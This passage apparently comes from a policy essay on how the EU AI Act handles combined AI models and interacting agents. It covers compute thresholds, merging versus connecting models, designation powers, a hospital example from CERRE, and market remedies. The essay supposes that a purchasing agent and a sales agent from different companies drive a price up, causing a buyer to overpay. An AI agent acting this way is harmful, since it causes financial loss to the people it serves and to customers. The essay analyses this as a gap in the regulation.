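Connecting models involves no retraining. The planning model sends text to the coding model, and both keep the parameters their developers gave them. The integrator has used no computation to modify either model, and it has built an AI system. CMS similarly concludes that a company that modestly fine-tunes a model and puts it into its own branded chatbot remains only a system provider.

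The result would be different if the integrator could merge the three models by combining their parameters into one model. When the Commission decides whether a merged model presents systemic risk, it adds up the computation used to train all the source models.

| What the integrator does | Computation that counts | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Connects the three models through messages | 6 × 10^24 for each model | No |
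| Merges them into one model | 1.8 × 10^25 in total | Yes |
| Trains a new model on their outputs | The new training, plus generating any non-public training data | Only if this exceeds 10^25 |

The last row describes distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The Commission doesn't count the computation used to train those other models, so the integrator could transfer many of the combination's skills to one small model and remain far below the threshold. But that would at least give the Commission a single model to examine.

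The integrator of the connected models is probably not a model provider, because the test for becoming one concerns changes to a model, and the Act treats a model with added components as a system. Lawyers could still argue otherwise, because the one-third figure is only indicative, the underlying test is a significant change in capabilities, and the combination can do things that none of the models could do before.

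The Commission's better option is its power to designate individual models as posing systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII include the tools a model can use, so the Commission could designate the planning model on the grounds that the other two are its tools. Its guidelines also advise providers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect their model to use. After designation, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

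The duties would then fall on the planning model's developer, which may never have heard of the research assistant, rather than on the integrator that chose the combination. They would begin only when the Commission informed the developer of its decision. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that rules for the original developers can become ineffective when other companies improve a model's capabilities or weaken its safety features. It considers direct duties on those companies as one remedy. Such duties would help here only if they also covered companies that connect models without modifying them.

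The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the one-third rule since July 2025. *Usmernenia Komisie o rozsahu povinností poskytovateľov modelov AI na všeobecné účely* (2025), the Slovak edition of its guidelines, gives one third and is dated 19 November 2025, when the guidelines were formally issued. The Commission's questions and answers give the same figure. The Commission says in the guidelines that few modifications currently reach this limit and that the approach may change as companies use more computation to modify models.

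A change to the systemic-risk threshold could matter more. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and work on systemic-risk criteria as less urgent. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, stronger models would fall below it, and a combination of them would be more likely to match the most advanced models. Criteria based on what a model can do with its tools would address the problem more directly.

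Nobody has shown how large this gap is in practice. The formal proof that two agents together can reach a goal neither could reach alone doesn't show that weaker models combined can match the strongest. The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises with the best models, so a combination has to keep improving to meet it.

### Agents that meet in a market

The purchasing agent and the sales agent that drive up a price belong to different companies. Neither agent is high-risk, and each works as its seller described. If they run on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider would have to examine the price rise only if the rise counted as a systemic risk.

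Interactions between systems can cause problems even when every system has an owner. CERRE describes a hospital with four high-risk systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk from surgery, another advises on anaesthesia, a third raises the alarm if a patient on the ward deteriorates, and a fourth helps allocate beds. The alarm system is less sensitive for patients whom the first system rated low-risk, to spare nurses false alarms. The first vendor then releases a planned update, based on newer patient data, that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly people. The risk ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

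No vendor has made a substantial modification, and CERRE asks how the Act should divide responsibility when this happens. But each vendor must at least manage the risks of its own system and, where relevant, monitor how it interacts with other AI systems. The hospital chose to connect the systems, so it can ask the vendors to announce updates and test the whole chain after each one. In the market, no company has connected the purchasing agent to the sales agent as the hospital did, and neither seller has a duty to monitor its product.

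It is also doubtful that the model provider would have to report the overpayment. The European Commission applies the same list of serious harms to models as the Act does to systems, and the list includes serious harm to property. The provider would say that paying too much is a financial loss and leaves property undamaged. A lawyer for the buyer could reply that the Act doesn't limit the phrase to physical damage. Even if the lawyer is right, the provider couldn't report the harm until it learned that its model was involved.

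No authority could order either seller to correct the interaction under the AI Act, since neither has broken it. Competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies that restrict competition, but two agents that merely react to each other's prices and orders may not have engaged in either, especially as the buyer is harming itself. The buyer may have a claim under its contract with the agent's seller, but customers who pay more as a result usually have no contract with that seller.

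EU financial law deals with a similar problem by giving duties to marketplaces as well as traders. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must have controls to prevent disorderly trading, and stock exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. An online marketplace for industrial supplies could similarly pause sales of any product whose price doubles within an hour, though the AI Act doesn't require it to. If the two agents negotiate by email, no marketplace can step in, and the price stops rising only when one agent reaches a limit set by its own company.
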